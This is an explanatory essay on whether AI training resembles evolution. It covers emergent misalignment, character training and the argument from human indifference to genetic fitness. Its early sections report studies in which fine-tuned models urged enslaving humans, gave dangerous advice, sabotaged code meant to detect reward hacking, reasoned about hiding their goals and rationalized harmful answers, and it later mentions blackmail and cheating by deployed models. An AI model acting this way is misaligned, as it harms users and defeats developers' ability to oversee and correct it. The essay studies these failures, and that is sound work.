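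Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, compare a language model to an author who can write many characters. During pretraining, the model learns to simulate real people, fictional heroes and villains, and robots. Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the helpful assistant that users talk to. This account, the persona selection model, would explain some odd behavior. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* recounts that Claude once told the company's employees it would deliver snacks in person "wearing a navy blue blazer and a red ...". Nobody would have trained Claude to say that, but a human character might well say it.

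If this account is right, a model could act out of something like guilt or loyalty without any counterpart to the brain circuits that produce them in people. The worry that AI will lack social instincts unless developers build them in would then be less pressing. But text also depicts many liars and murderers, and a small amount of training might make the model act like one of them.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with security flaws without disclosing them. None of the examples was about ethics or AI. The fine-tuned model nevertheless said that AI should enslave humans and gave users dangerous advice. On a selected set of open-ended questions unrelated to code, it gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The same sort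 of training did not have this effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The flawed code alone therefore can't explain the change, and what the code implied about its writer also mattered.

Models can also develop a bad character from ordinary reward hacking. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it in real Anthropic coding environments where the cheats worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time. In half of its responses to simple questions about its goals, it reasoned about hiding them. Standard safety training made it behave well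 in conversations but not in agentic tasks.

A person probably wouldn't change this much. A programmer paid to plant security flaws for a few weeks might become more cynical and cut more corners at work, but would be unlikely to conclude that machines should enslave humanity. People have a lifetime of other experience that keeps their character stable. They can also explain to themselves why they did it, perhaps because they needed the money. Developers relying on the comparison with human learning would probably have expected much narrower damage.

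A reader is a better human comparison than the programmer. Someone who reads about a character secretly sabotaging a customer's software will expect that character to lie in other situations too. The reader has learned what sort of person the character is, without becoming wicked. According to the persona selection model, fine-tuning does something similar, except that the language model then speaks and acts as the character. This would explain why an innocent reason for writing insecure code makes such a difference. It would also explain why MacDiarmid and colleagues found that telling a model during training that cheating was allowed cut its misbehavior elsewhere by 75 to 90 percent, even though it cheated just as much. In a 2026 study, however, Jose and Stastny found that training models on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable did not prevent wider misalignment once a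 model learned to hack.

Developers also try to give a model a good character that later training won't undo. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested how well this works. They trained versions of gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, to follow a constitution with five rules, including rules against causing harm and gaming evaluations. Then they rewarded both these versions and the original model for answering harmful requests rewritten as math problems. After 60 steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82 percent of such requests, up from 8 percent, compared with 60 percent for the character-trained models. By 120 steps, the character-trained models had reached about the same rate as the original.

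Before giving a harmful answer, the character-trained models argued in their reasoning 92 percent of the time that their rules did not apply, for instance because a homemade blade was "just a small weapon". The original model did this 34 percent of the time, and often just treated the request as a problem to solve. The new behavior also spread less widely than in the earlier experiments. On a separate honesty test, the character-trained models lied barely more often than before.

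These models seem more like people who keep their principles and find excuses for breaking them than like villains. That failing is more familiar in humans than the one Betley and colleagues found, but it is hardly safer in an AI, because the model may still give the right answers when developers ask about its values. The failing was also hard to reverse. Khursheed and colleagues showed the models the constitution again and began the models' reasoning with a reminder of it, but neither step brought harmful answers close to their original level.

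## Natural selection and gradient descent compared

Natural selection produced the innate rewards behind human motives. Forecasters often compare it with gradient descent, because both improve a system through many small changes and neither plans ahead. If the two work in the same way, what evolution produced is evidence about what training will produce. Natural selection and gradient descent are mathematically the same in some idealized cases, but real evolution is far from those cases.

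### What natural selection optimizes

The biologist Richard Lewontin stated the theory of natural selection in 1978 as three principles, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* sets out:

1. Individuals within a species vary.
2. The variation is partly heritable, so that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals.
3. Different variants leave different numbers of offspring.

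For example, wolves with longer legs catch more prey, raise more young and pass on their long legs, so long legs become more common.

Lewontin's earlier 1970 version required fitness itself to be heritable. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, explains why this is too strict. If tall individuals have more offspring in one generation and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller on average, even if height no longer affects how many offspring anyone has.

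The later version has exceptions too. If two types of microbe always split in two, but one splits twice as fast, the faster type takes over even though every individual leaves two offspring. All three principles can also hold while nothing changes. If each of two genes spreads only when it is the rarer one, the population settles at half of each and stays there.

None of the principles is about improvement. Natural selection optimizes only in a relative sense: variants become more common if they out-reproduce their current rivals. A population can even die out while it is adapting. Kopp and Matuszewski (2013), in *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*, explain that when the climate keeps changing and the best value of a trait changes with it, the population evolves toward that value but always lags behind it. If the climate changes too fast, even the best-adapted individuals have low fitness,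 and the population shrinks to extinction. In most training runs, by contrast, the measure of error stays fixed, and a lower error is better regardless of how other networks do. The main exceptions are systems that train against copies of themselves, such as some game-playing programs.

### The equations side by side

Biologists can predict how far a trait will move in one generation. The simplest formula is the breeder's equation,

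R = h²S.

In the breeder's equation, R = h²S, S is the difference between the selected parents' average and the whole population's average. R is the resulting difference between the offspring's average and the old population average. The heritability h² is the share of the trait's variance that comes from genetic differences. If plants average 100 cm, the selected parents average 110 cm and h² is 0.4, the offspring should average 104 cm. The equation relies on the parents' genetic values following a bell curve, but Houchmandzadeh (2013) points out in *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations* that nobody can observe this distribution directly.

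Russell Lande's equation extends this to several traits at once:

Δz = Gβ.

Here z is the list of average trait values and Δz is how much they change in one generation. The selection gradient β has one number for each trait, which measures how steeply fitness rises with that trait when the others stay the same. Together these numbers give the direction in which fitness rises fastest. G is a table with the genetic variance of each trait on its diagonal and the genetic covariances between pairs of traits elsewhere. A covariance is positive when genes that raise one trait tend to raise the other.

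The update in gradient descent looks similar:

Δθ = −η∇L.

θ is the list of the network's weights, and Δθ is how much they change in one step. L is the loss, the measure of error. Its gradient ∇L has one number for each weight, which measures how steeply the loss rises with that weight. The minus sign makes the step go downhill, and the learning rate η sets its size.

Both equations multiply a direction of improvement by a factor that determines the response. In plain gradient descent this factor is a single number, the learning rate, so the weights move in the direction of steepest descent. In Lande's equation it is a matrix of genetic variances and covariances, so the population can deviate from the direction of steepest improvement toward the combination of traits with the most genetic variation.

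Suppose two traits each have a genetic variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.6, so that G = [[1, 0.6], [0.6, 1]]. Selection acts only on the first trait, with β = (0.5, 0). Then

Δz₁ = 1 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.5

Δz₂ = 0.6 × 0.5 + 1 × 0 = 0.3.

The second trait moves more than half as far as the first, although increasing it does not affect fitness. Biologists call this the indirect response to selection, and *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection* calculates it the same way, by multiplying the covariances by the selection on the other traits. A trait can even move against selection. If fitness falls slightly as the second trait rises, so that β = (0.5, −0.2), the traits change by 0.38 and 0.1, so the second trait still increases.

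Mallard, Afonso and colleagues (2023), in *Selection and the direction of phenotypic evolution*, kept three populations of a small worm for 50 generations, making their surroundings saltier for the first 35. They tracked body size and six measures of how the worms moved. Measurements of the ancestors predicted the overall direction of evolution, but individual traits did not always move in the direction of selection, or the same way in all three populations. About three quarters of the genetic variation lay along one combination of traits, which only partly matched the combination that selection favored.

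### What plays the part of covariance in a network

Plain gradient descent has no covariances between weights, but it does have them between behaviors. For example, a network might have only two weights, a and b, with a first behavior of strength a and a second of strength 0.6a + 0.8b. If training rewards only the first behavior, again with a slope of 0.5, and the learning rate is 1, one step raises a by 0.5 and leaves b unchanged. The first behavior therefore rises by 0.5 and the second by 0.3, as in the biological example.

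More generally, let J be the table of how strongly each behavior responds to each weight, and let β now measure how steeply the reward rises with each behavior. A small step changes the behaviors by approximately

ηJJᵀβ,

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. So ηJJᵀ plays the part of G. Two behaviors have a large covariance if they depend on the same weights in the same way.

Emergent misalignment may be an indirect response of this kind. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o only to write insecure code, and its answers about humans and AI changed too. If so, the persona selection model would be a theory that behaviors share weights when they belong to the same sort of character.

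A covariance measured before training may be a poor guide to a long training run, because J changes as the weights change. Biologists have a similar problem, since G also evolves. But covariances in G describe differences between individuals, which selection can use up. A network's covariances come from its own structure, so they can persist even when there is no variation left to select from.

### When selection amounts to gradient descent

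The equations for natural selection and gradient descent resemble each other, but natural selection tries random changes and keeps some of them instead of calculating a gradient. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin et al., 2020) proved that this process can be equivalent to gradient descent.

Their procedure starts with one network and adds a small random number, with standard deviation σ, to every weight. If this mutation lowers the loss, the network keeps it. If the mutation raises the loss by ΔL, the network keeps it with probability e^(−kΔL), where a larger k means stricter selection. Then the process repeats. As the mutations become very small, the average path of the weights approaches

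dθ/dt = −(kσ²/2)∇L,

which is gradient descent with a learning rate of kσ²/2. Mutations are equally likely in every direction, but the network rejects some of the uphill ones, and the surplus of downhill ones points along the gradient on average. If the network rejects every harmful mutation, the average path still runs straight downhill, but its speed no longer depends on the steepness of the slope.

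Whitelam and colleagues checked this on small networks that learned to reproduce a sine curve. In one test, they averaged 100 evolved copies of a network with 7,489 weights and got essentially the same network that gradient descent produced. In another, they allowed some harmful mutations. Single runs then looked little like gradient descent, and only the average of 1,000 runs came close. This weakens the result as a guide to biology, because evolution on Earth has run only once.

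A similar proof deals with natural selection itself. It imagines a parent with two slightly different offspring, of which the fitter is more likely to become the next parent. The result is a noisy climb up the fitness gradient, provided that

- fitness is a fixed function of the genome;
- the genome is a list of continuous numbers, and its length never changes;
- mutations are equally likely in every direction;
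- mutations are vanishingly small;
- the population never has more than one or two members;
- individuals do not exchange genes.

The last two conditions can be dropped if every gene eventually mixes through the whole population, which means the population never splits into separate species. Real evolution doesn't fully meet any of the six conditions. For instance, DNA is made of discrete letters, and an organism's fitness depends on its rivals.

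Critics also doubt how much this proof shows even when its conditions hold. Any smooth landscape looks like a plain slope on a small enough scale, so a method that tries only tiny changes can follow only the gradient. Very different methods would therefore all count as gradient descent. The randomness also differs from that in ordinary training, because mutations in the proof change each weight independently. Training randomness comes from the batch of examples used at each step, so weights that respond to the same examples move together.

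Defenders reply that such details don't affect the main lesson people draw from evolution, that selecting for something need not produce a system that wants it. They are probably right, but then the lesson doesn't depend on the proof either, because the agent that kept collecting useless keys is direct evidence for it.

### Selecting genomes and setting weights

The most important difference between natural selection and gradient descent is what they change. Gradient descent sets the weights that produce a network's behavior, while natural selection changes genomes, which build brains that then learn. In *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, a question on the forum LessWrong, CuriousApe11 (2023) asks whether gradient descent should therefore be compared with learning in the brain rather than with evolution.

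Steven Byrnes answered that this is basically correct, because evolution mostly designed a learning algorithm and its rewards. He noted that another school, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, considers learning during life less important. If that school is right, the genome specifies more of the adult mind, and evolution more closely resembles training.

A simple calculation supports Byrnes, at least about the details. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each with four possible values (2 bits), so it holds about 6 billion bits. The brain has something like 100 trillion connections, so the genome has less than one bit for every 10,000 of them. It can't specify the strength of each connection and has to rely on general rules for growth and learning. It could still specify a few important innate circuits in detail, because they need only a small part of the brain's connections.

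Gradient descent can adjust every weight in response to every batch of examples, so it can build a goal, or a habit that looks like one, directly into the network. Natural selection could only influence human goals indirectly, through rewards and learning rules, and each round of selection took a generation. We should therefore expect training to control a model's behavior more tightly than evolution controls ours, at least in situations that training covers, since neither process tests behavior in situations it doesn't cover.

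The closest counterpart to evolution in AI development may be the developers, who try out network designs, rewards and training methods and keep the ones that work. Gradient descent could also become more like evolution. Another reply to CuriousApe11 suggests that future systems may do much more learning of their own. Gradient descent would then shape a learner, as evolution did.

Evolution also differs from gradient descent because it acts on populations. A population can contain several types that each do well because the others exist, whereas a training run usually produces one network. Sexual reproduction recombines genes every generation, so a gene spreads only if it works well with many different sets of other genes. A weight is always combined with the same other weights, so its usefulness can depend entirely on them.

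Evolution is also subject to genetic drift, random change that occurs because some individuals happen to leave more offspring than others. *Unidirectional response to bidirectional selection on body size II. Quantitative genetics* simulates drift by adding a random change with variance G/Nₑ in every generation, where G is the genetic variance and Nₑ is the effective population size (roughly the number of individuals that breed). With a G of 1 and an Nₑ of 25, a typical random change is 0.2, which is two thirds of the indirect response in the worked example. With an Nₑ of 10,000, a typical change is 0.01.

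### Training language models by evolution

Researchers can test whether some of these differences matter by training the same model with an evolutionary method and with gradient descent. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models with evolution strategies, a method that uses mutation and selection but still sets the weights directly. Their experiments therefore test the effect of the search method, but not the effect of selecting genomes.

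At each step, the method makes 30 copies of the model and adds small random changes to all the weights of each copy. It scores the copies and then updates the original model:

θ_new = θ_old + α(1/N)ΣZₙεₙ,

where N is the number of copies, εₙ is the random change to copy n, and Zₙ is that copy's score relative to the others. The step size α plays the same role as a learning rate. The model moves toward changes that scored above average and away from those that scored below. It loosely satisfies Lewontin's principles, because the copies vary and the better ones contribute more to the next generation.

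Qiu and colleagues compared this with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that samples several answers from one model and uses gradients to make the better ones more likely. They rewarded a model with 7 billion weights only for how close each answer's length came to that of the shortest correct answer, such as "Red" for "Name one primary color". A model can hack this reward by producing something short and meaningless.

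Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for drifting away from the original model's behavior. With little or no penalty, models trained with GRPO sometimes produced nonsense symbols instead of words. Models trained with evolution strategies never did, even though they had no penalty. The table gives averages over four runs per setting, leaving out runs that hacked the reward, with standard deviations in brackets.

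| Method | Drift penalty | Reward | Drift from original model | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0.867 (0.054) | 0.861 (0.614) | Sometimes |
| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 (0.060) | 1.354 (0.873) | Sometimes |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 (0.038) | 1.591 (0.811) | None seen |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 (0.062) | 1.384 (1.187) | None seen |
| Evolution, smaller mutations | None | 0.889 (0.004) | 0.274 (0.096) | None seen |
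| Evolution, larger mutations | None | 0.919 (0.008) | 0.813 (0.212) | None seen |

Evolution strategies were also more stable. Qiu and colleagues report that GRPO's rewards varied 15.5 times as much between runs, but this compares GRPO's least consistent setting with the most consistent setting for evolution strategies. Between the settings with the highest rewards, the ratio is just under 5, which is still a clear difference, though it comes from one model, one task and very few runs.

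Qiu and colleagues suggest that evolution strategies resist hacking because they reward a whole neighborhood of similar models. If a hack works only with very particular weights, most of the mutated copies will fail at it and score badly. This explanation is plausible but untested. Even if it is right, evolution strategies should still reward a hack that works after small changes to the weights. Writing code that detects a test and prints the expected answer might be one example.

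Another reason for caution is that the comparison depends on how well the researchers set up reinforcement learning. On Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, Qiu and colleagues found that one small model reached 37.3 percent accuracy with evolution strategies and at most 14.8 percent with GRPO. For the same model, *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports 53.0 percent with evolution strategies and 56.4 percent with GRPO, which also did slightly better on most of the paper's other tests. The paper does not cover reward hacking, but a better GRPO setup might have reduced reward hacking too.

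The two methods change a model's weights very differently even when its accuracy ends up similar. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a model with 4 billion weights on four tasks in turn. Evolution strategies moved the weights 87 to 107 times as far as GRPO did, and nearly all of this movement was random. Along directions that don't affect the score, the expected squared distance is

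α²Td/N,

where T is the number of steps and d is the number of weights. For the first task this predicts a distance of about 87, and the measured distance was 87.3. As with genetic drift, the variance is inversely proportional to the population size.

Training also changed skills outside the current task. Before the model had trained on any chemistry, training on other tasks with evolution strategies raised its chemistry score from 63 to about 69 percent, while GRPO produced little such improvement. But over all four tasks, its score on a general knowledge test fell from 77.5 to 73.8 percent with evolution strategies and rose to 78.3 percent with GRPO. Abdi and colleagues also found that a model kept losing an older skill long after it had stopped improving on the new task.

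They blame the large movement of the weights, but Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*. They found that a small share of the weight changes produced all the improvement on the trained task, and that models largely kept their other skills under suitable training settings. They attribute the earlier losses of skills to overfitting on small training sets. Both earlier teams used only 200 examples per task.

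Ba and colleagues also found that evolution strategies preserved a wider range of correct solutions. The researchers measured how often a model got at least one answer right in 16 or 32 attempts. After training on easy mathematics problems, GRPO models did worse than the original model on both measures in 15 of 18 comparisons, even though GRPO raised average accuracy on a single attempt. Evolution strategies raised the averages for one, 16 and 32 attempts. Reinforcement learning with GRPO had made the models more reliable at solutions they already favored, but less likely to find correct solutions they had found only occasionally before training.

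## The argument from human indifference to genetic fitness

Most people who understand natural selection know roughly what they could do to spread their genes, and they do something else. Some AI safety researchers take this as a warning. If natural selection produced minds that are indifferent to what it favored, training may produce AI systems that are indifferent to what developers trained them to do. The argument runs as follows:

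1. Natural selection shaped humans for inclusive genetic fitness, which is an organism's contribution to spreading its genes, through its own offspring and through its effect on relatives.
2. Humans who understand fitness still do not aim at it.
3. AI training resembles natural selection in the relevant way.
4. Therefore, trained AI systems will probably not aim at what their developers trained them for.

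People draw either a modest or a strong conclusion from human indifference to genetic fitness. The modest conclusion is that a trained system's goals will differ somewhat from its training target, and the strong one is that the difference will be catastrophic. Many critics of the strong conclusion accept the modest one, so the two sides are sometimes arguing about different claims.

### How an illustration became a central argument

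Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, gave the argument much of its vocabulary. Training searches through possible networks for one that scores well on the developers' objective, O_base. The resulting network may itself search through possible plans for ones that score well on an objective of its own, O_mesa. If the network plans perfectly,

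θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)].

Here θ stands for the network's weights, θ* for the weights that training selects, and π_θ for the network's policy, its rule for choosing actions. E is an average over situations, and argmax denotes the value that makes that average highest.

The developers' objective scores only the policy, not the goal behind it. Suppose pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns the lamp on. A system that values light and a system that values pressing buttons will both press the button as often as they can.

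Hubinger and colleagues used evolution as an example from outside machine learning. Plants only follow rules that selection has favored, but humans make plans, and some plan not to have children. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues warned that they did not expect the comparison to survive intense scrutiny and offered it as an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof. An existence proof shows that a mismatch between goals and what selection favors can happen, but not how likely or how large it is.

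In *A Central AI Alignment Problem* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, uses the same comparison to make a much stronger claim about AI. He points out that our ape ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. They couldn't reason about genetic fitness. Modern humans can, but they didn't start eating and having sex for the sake of their genes. They invented condoms, and they would fight anyone who tried to replace their enjoyment of good food with a calculation of its genetic benefits. Soares expects something similar when an AI's abilities extend far beyond its training, but that is a further claim that needs its own arguments.

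In 2025, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of the same institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, they use evolution in the fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", to answer the natural thought that developers who keep selecting friendly AI systems will end up with friendly ones.

The argument's main example is food. Soares explained on the podcast Clearer Thinking that our ancestors' taste for sugar and fat led them to eat healthily, but technology then gave people Oreos and Doritos. A small difference between what people pursued and what was good for them became a large one. People now make sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy.

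Contraception works the same way. Sex and sweetness were proxies for fitness, and new technology let people have each without the benefit that used to come with it. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a similar case, in which a robot values having dust in its vacuum cleaner. It cleans floors well until it discovers that it can vacuum up the soil in a potted plant.

Yudkowsky and Soares draw a conclusion much stronger than an existence proof. *Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes them as writing that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", no matter how its developers trained it.

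### What selection favored

Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI and psychology, objects that fitness was never the target of natural selection. In *Genetic Fitness Is a Measure of Selection Strength, Not the Selection Target* (Sotala, 2023), he illustrates this with a breeder who wants light-colored moths and starts with 100 moths whose color depends on one gene. Of these, 36 have two copies of the light version, 48 have one copy of each version, and 16 have two copies of the dark version, for a total of 120 light copies and 80 dark ones.

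The breeder keeps all 36 of the first group, 36 of the second and 8 of the third, and each of these moths passes on 100 copies. The next generation gets 5,400 light copies and 2,600 dark ones. The light version's fitness is 5,400/120 = 45, and the dark version's is 2,600/80 = 32.5.

The breeder selected for lightness, and these numbers measure how strongly. It would be odd to say the breeder selected for fitness, because whatever a breeder picks has the highest fitness by definition. *Concepts of Fitness and Selection* (2013) compares four definitions of fitness and likewise argues that fitness under each can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection.

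Sotala thinks the same is true when birds do the selecting. The color this selection favors also depends on the surroundings. Dark moths did better in English cities blackened by soot, and light moths did better again once pollution fell.

On this view, selection favored particular desires, such as wanting sex, wanting children and wanting to protect them. Most people still have these desires. Sotala therefore thinks the human case is, if anything, weak evidence that trained goals last. An AI trained consistently toward one goal might keep it even more reliably than people keep their desire for children, since that desire has always competed with others.

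One reader accepted most of the biology but not the conclusion. A breeder chooses a color, and the moths' chances of reproducing depend on that choice. In the wild, dark moths spread after soot blackens the trees because their color helps them survive and reproduce. Survival and reproduction are therefore closer to being the target than any color is.

The reader also doubted that a changing target makes evolution different from AI training. AlphaGo, a Go program trained partly by playing against itself, might learn a tactic that beats weak opponents and abandon it once its opponents can counter it. Sotala replied that AlphaGo was always rewarded for winning, whereas selection can favor bacteria that make a toxin and later favor those that don't. But making a toxin seems more like a tactic than like winning, because it spreads when it helps bacteria multiply and disappears when it doesn't.

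Selection can reasonably be described as favoring fitness or as favoring particular traits. In *The Standard Analogy* (Davis, 2024), a fictional dialogue, an optimist about AI points out that one could say a farmer breeds cows for fitness, although everyone would say the farmer breeds them for milk. Described in the second way, selection shaped humans to mate, hunt, find allies and avoid disease, and humans turned out much as one would expect.

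The argument doesn't have to depend on whether "misaligned" is the right description of humans. In *Are Humans Misaligned with Evolution?* (2023), a debate with Jacob Cannell, a writer who uses the name TekhneMakre concludes that it is the wrong word, because evolution doesn't have goals like a person's. But evolution still selected strongly for genetic fitness and produced planners that pursue something else. Sotala doesn't dispute a modest claim of this sort. He agrees that a drive can persist after it stops serving its original function, and denies only that people's behavior has changed beyond recognition.

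Biologists don't find it surprising that people act on drives that no longer raise their fitness. Before the 1980s, they often modeled animals as fitness maximizers, though few took this literally. In the late 1980s, the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby explicitly rejected that model as a description of how animals and people decide. They argued that organisms execute adaptations, which means acting on many specific drives, preferences and emotions that used to raise fitness, even where these no longer do. Someone who eats a whole packet of biscuits is executing an adaptation for finding energy-rich food.

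A 1991 simulation by David Ackley and Michael Littman illustrates how such drives can evolve. Each simulated creature had one network that chose its actions and another, fixed by its genes, that evaluated its situation. Nothing in the simulated world labeled food as good or predators as bad. Creatures whose networks evaluated situations badly learned harmful behavior, such as running toward predators. Over many generations, selection favored evaluation networks that led to useful learning, without giving any creature a concept of fitness.

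### Fertility and human success

*Evolution Solved Alignment (What Sharp Left Turn?)* (Cannell, 2023) argues that people who call humans a failure of alignment are using the wrong measure. Cannell estimates that humans have been more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical great ape species, measured by the number of copies of their genes. If intelligence usually made a species lose interest in reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of cities built by intelligent dinosaurs or elephants. Instead, the only species known to have developed advanced technology has become very numerous.

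TekhneMakre objects that selection is relative, so it doesn't favor large populations as such. Suppose gene A makes its carriers reproduce slightly more than others, but each copy makes the whole species reproduce slightly less. Gene B has the opposite effects. Gene A will spread to every member of the species, even if the species then dies out, while B will disappear. Cannell replies that competition between larger groups holds back genes like A. He also thinks humans do well on any reasonable measure, so the choice of measure doesn't affect his point.

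But a measure of success can't show what people are trying to do. TekhneMakre points out that few men want to donate sperm, which would be an easy way to have many more children. Cannell replies that some men go to great lengths to do so, and that a few have even committed serious crimes. He also says, correctly, that individual failure is normal, since in many species most individuals never reproduce. But we learn nothing about an animal's aims from its early death, while we learn a good deal about a healthy person's aims when they could easily have six children and choose to have one.

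Soares has answered critics in a similar way. He agrees that people care about having children, but says they regularly trade fitness for other things. If someone offered to replace his enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a device that was better at finding safe places with plenty of food, Soares would refuse. Most people probably would too, even though the device would do more for their fitness and would not make them less attractive to potential mates. People also care about their children, but not especially about whether their children have genomes.

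Contraception is a fairly weak example of human indifference to genetic fitness. Yudkowsky describes it as part of a late, rapid growth in technology that broke the link between human behavior and fitness. Sotala replies that people have always limited their families, sometimes by infanticide. Among the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, parents killed about one fifth of children. In a study of the Ayoreo in Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Cannell adds that devices resembling condoms are at least 5,000 years old. Sexual desire alone was never enough to produce surviving children, because somebody also had to want to raise them.

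Many people also still want children. Sotala cites a 2022 study in which 22 percent of the people polled neither had nor wanted children, which leaves 78 percent who had or wanted them. A reader commenting on Cannell's essay put world fertility in 2023 at 2.3 children per woman, slightly above the 2.1 usually quoted as enough for a stable population. The number needed is higher where more children die. Many developed countries were already below 2.1.

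These figures show that people aren't maximizing fitness, since most couples in rich countries could raise more children than they do. But the figures don't show that humans are failing as a species, because a fertility rate of 2.3 is not a collapse. They also don't show that low fertility will last. Suppose two groups start out equal in size, and women average 3 children in the first and 1.5 in the second. If children keep their parents' habits, after five generations the first group will be 32 times as large as the second and make up about 97 percent of the total.

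Children often don't keep their parents' habits. Fertility has fallen as countries have become richer, and culture can change much faster than genes. So we don't know whether selection will eventually restore high fertility. Even if it does, AI developers may not have several generations to correct a dangerous system.

Cannell's case matters more for the strong conclusion. People have not aimed at fitness, yet their genes have done very well so far. TekhneMakre's explanation is that technology is useful for almost any goal and also happened to let the population grow. To find out what people really want, we should look at what they do when they no longer need children for support or labor. Cannell considers predictions of future decline circular in this debate because they assume the kind of failure the argument is meant to prove.

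Cannell also admits that his comparison concerns a whole population, in which some individuals make up for others. If a single AI suddenly took over, a better comparison would be one medieval person who gained control of the world by magic. He estimates a 50 to 90 percent chance that human genes would still do reasonably well in that world, and considers the remaining risk high. The human record is therefore most reassuring if many AI systems with different faults share power.

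### What our ancestors could not know

Hubinger and colleagues noted in 2019 that humans couldn't have aimed at genetic fitness for most of their history, because they had no concept of it. Early humans could see food and feel pain, but they couldn't learn about DNA from what they saw or felt. To make them care about fitness, the genome would have had to specify the whole concept in advance.

Caring directly about genetic fitness might not have helped humans much. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To learn not to stub its toe, the child would have to work out that doing so slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. A child that dislikes pain would learn this much more easily. Because pain is usually bad for fitness, selection favoured a dislike of it, and the brain only had to plan how to avoid it.

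Language models have some representation of human values before post-training begins, because their training text contains many discussions of honesty, kindness and what people want. Developers can therefore reward behavior that fits a concept the model already has. By contrast, no prehistoric human understood genetic fitness, so selection could not favor people who pursued it deliberately. Modern people learn about fitness and don't adopt it as their goal, but this shows only that learning a concept late need not change existing goals.

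Soares is not reassured by models that answer moral questions well. Chimpanzees follow human cues more easily than squirrels do, but he sees no reason to think that a more intelligent chimpanzee would be more likely to give up its hunger and eat purely for fitness. An AI can understand what people value without wanting it, like the sociopaths in Byrnes's account of human motives.

Soares is right that understanding is not enough. But understanding does make a good goal easier to train, an advantage natural selection did not have. It also makes some bad goals easier to train, because a model that knows about kindness also knows about graders and rewards. In the experiments on o3, reinforcement learning made the model much more responsive to what it believed its grader wanted. We can't infer from the human case which of these concepts training will favor.

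Training also provides much more detailed feedback than selection does. The optimist in the dialogue *The Standard Analogy* compares fitness to a sparse reward, because it reveals how many copies of a gene survive but not which behavior was good. Developers can instead train a model on billions of examples of what they want and adjust its weights directly. The pessimist replies that developers follow this with reinforcement learning, which selects for whatever looks good to people. Detailed feedback rules out some possible goals, but it can't distinguish between goals that would lead to the same behavior in training.

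The analogy is strongest for situations that training doesn't cover. Humans evolved without condoms, sucralose or sperm banks, so selection had never acted on how people respond to these things. Developers can test AI systems in a far wider range of situations, but they may be unable to test some. One defender of the analogy asks how anyone could test what an AI would do if it were able to take over the world. Developers could give it a little power at a time, but that isn't the same as being able to take over. They could also try to convince it that it had already taken over, but a very capable system might not believe them.

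New situations don't always make people abandon what selection favored, though. Our ancestors often killed or shunned people who were violent at random, and most people today are very reluctant to kill, even with weapons that didn't exist when that reluctance evolved. But the reluctance seems weaker with drones than with rocks, it is nearly absent in a few people, and strong enough incentives can overcome it. One commentator who proposed this example gave it a B-minus as a reason for optimism about AI. That seems about right, since killing sometimes increased fitness and so selection didn't consistently act against it.

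Human drives can also produce very new behavior while remaining recognizable. For most of history nobody could eradicate a disease, and then people eradicated smallpox. The reader who debated Sotala used this example to show how an old, general motive, such as fear of death, can suddenly lead to actions that selection never had a chance to favor. Sotala answered that people in the distant past would have understood the motive and might well have cheered. An AI's behavior could change just as suddenly, and whether people welcomed the change would depend on which motives the AI had learned.

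### The exchange over the 2025 book

The philosopher William MacAskill raised several of these differences in a critical review of the book. He thinks the most basic is that developers are trying to make AI systems behave well in new environments, whereas nobody was trying to make humans pursue fitness in them. Developers can also observe a model in many chosen situations, including ones designed to make it fail. They can shape its behavior in detail, partly inspect its inner workings, and train away a general desire for power. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) adds that no engineer could pause evolution, check how it was going and make changes.

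Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who work at the AI company Mechanize, go further and deny that people generally fail to get what they train for. Like Byrnes, they compare gradient descent with human learning rather than with evolution. A child raised in a culture where everyone considers lending at interest immoral will very probably come to believe this too.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite six kinds of bad behavior as signs of "alien drives", including blackmail by one of Anthropic's models, cheating on coding tasks, and an episode in which the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this behavior is recognizably human, and they point out that Hitler was a real person.

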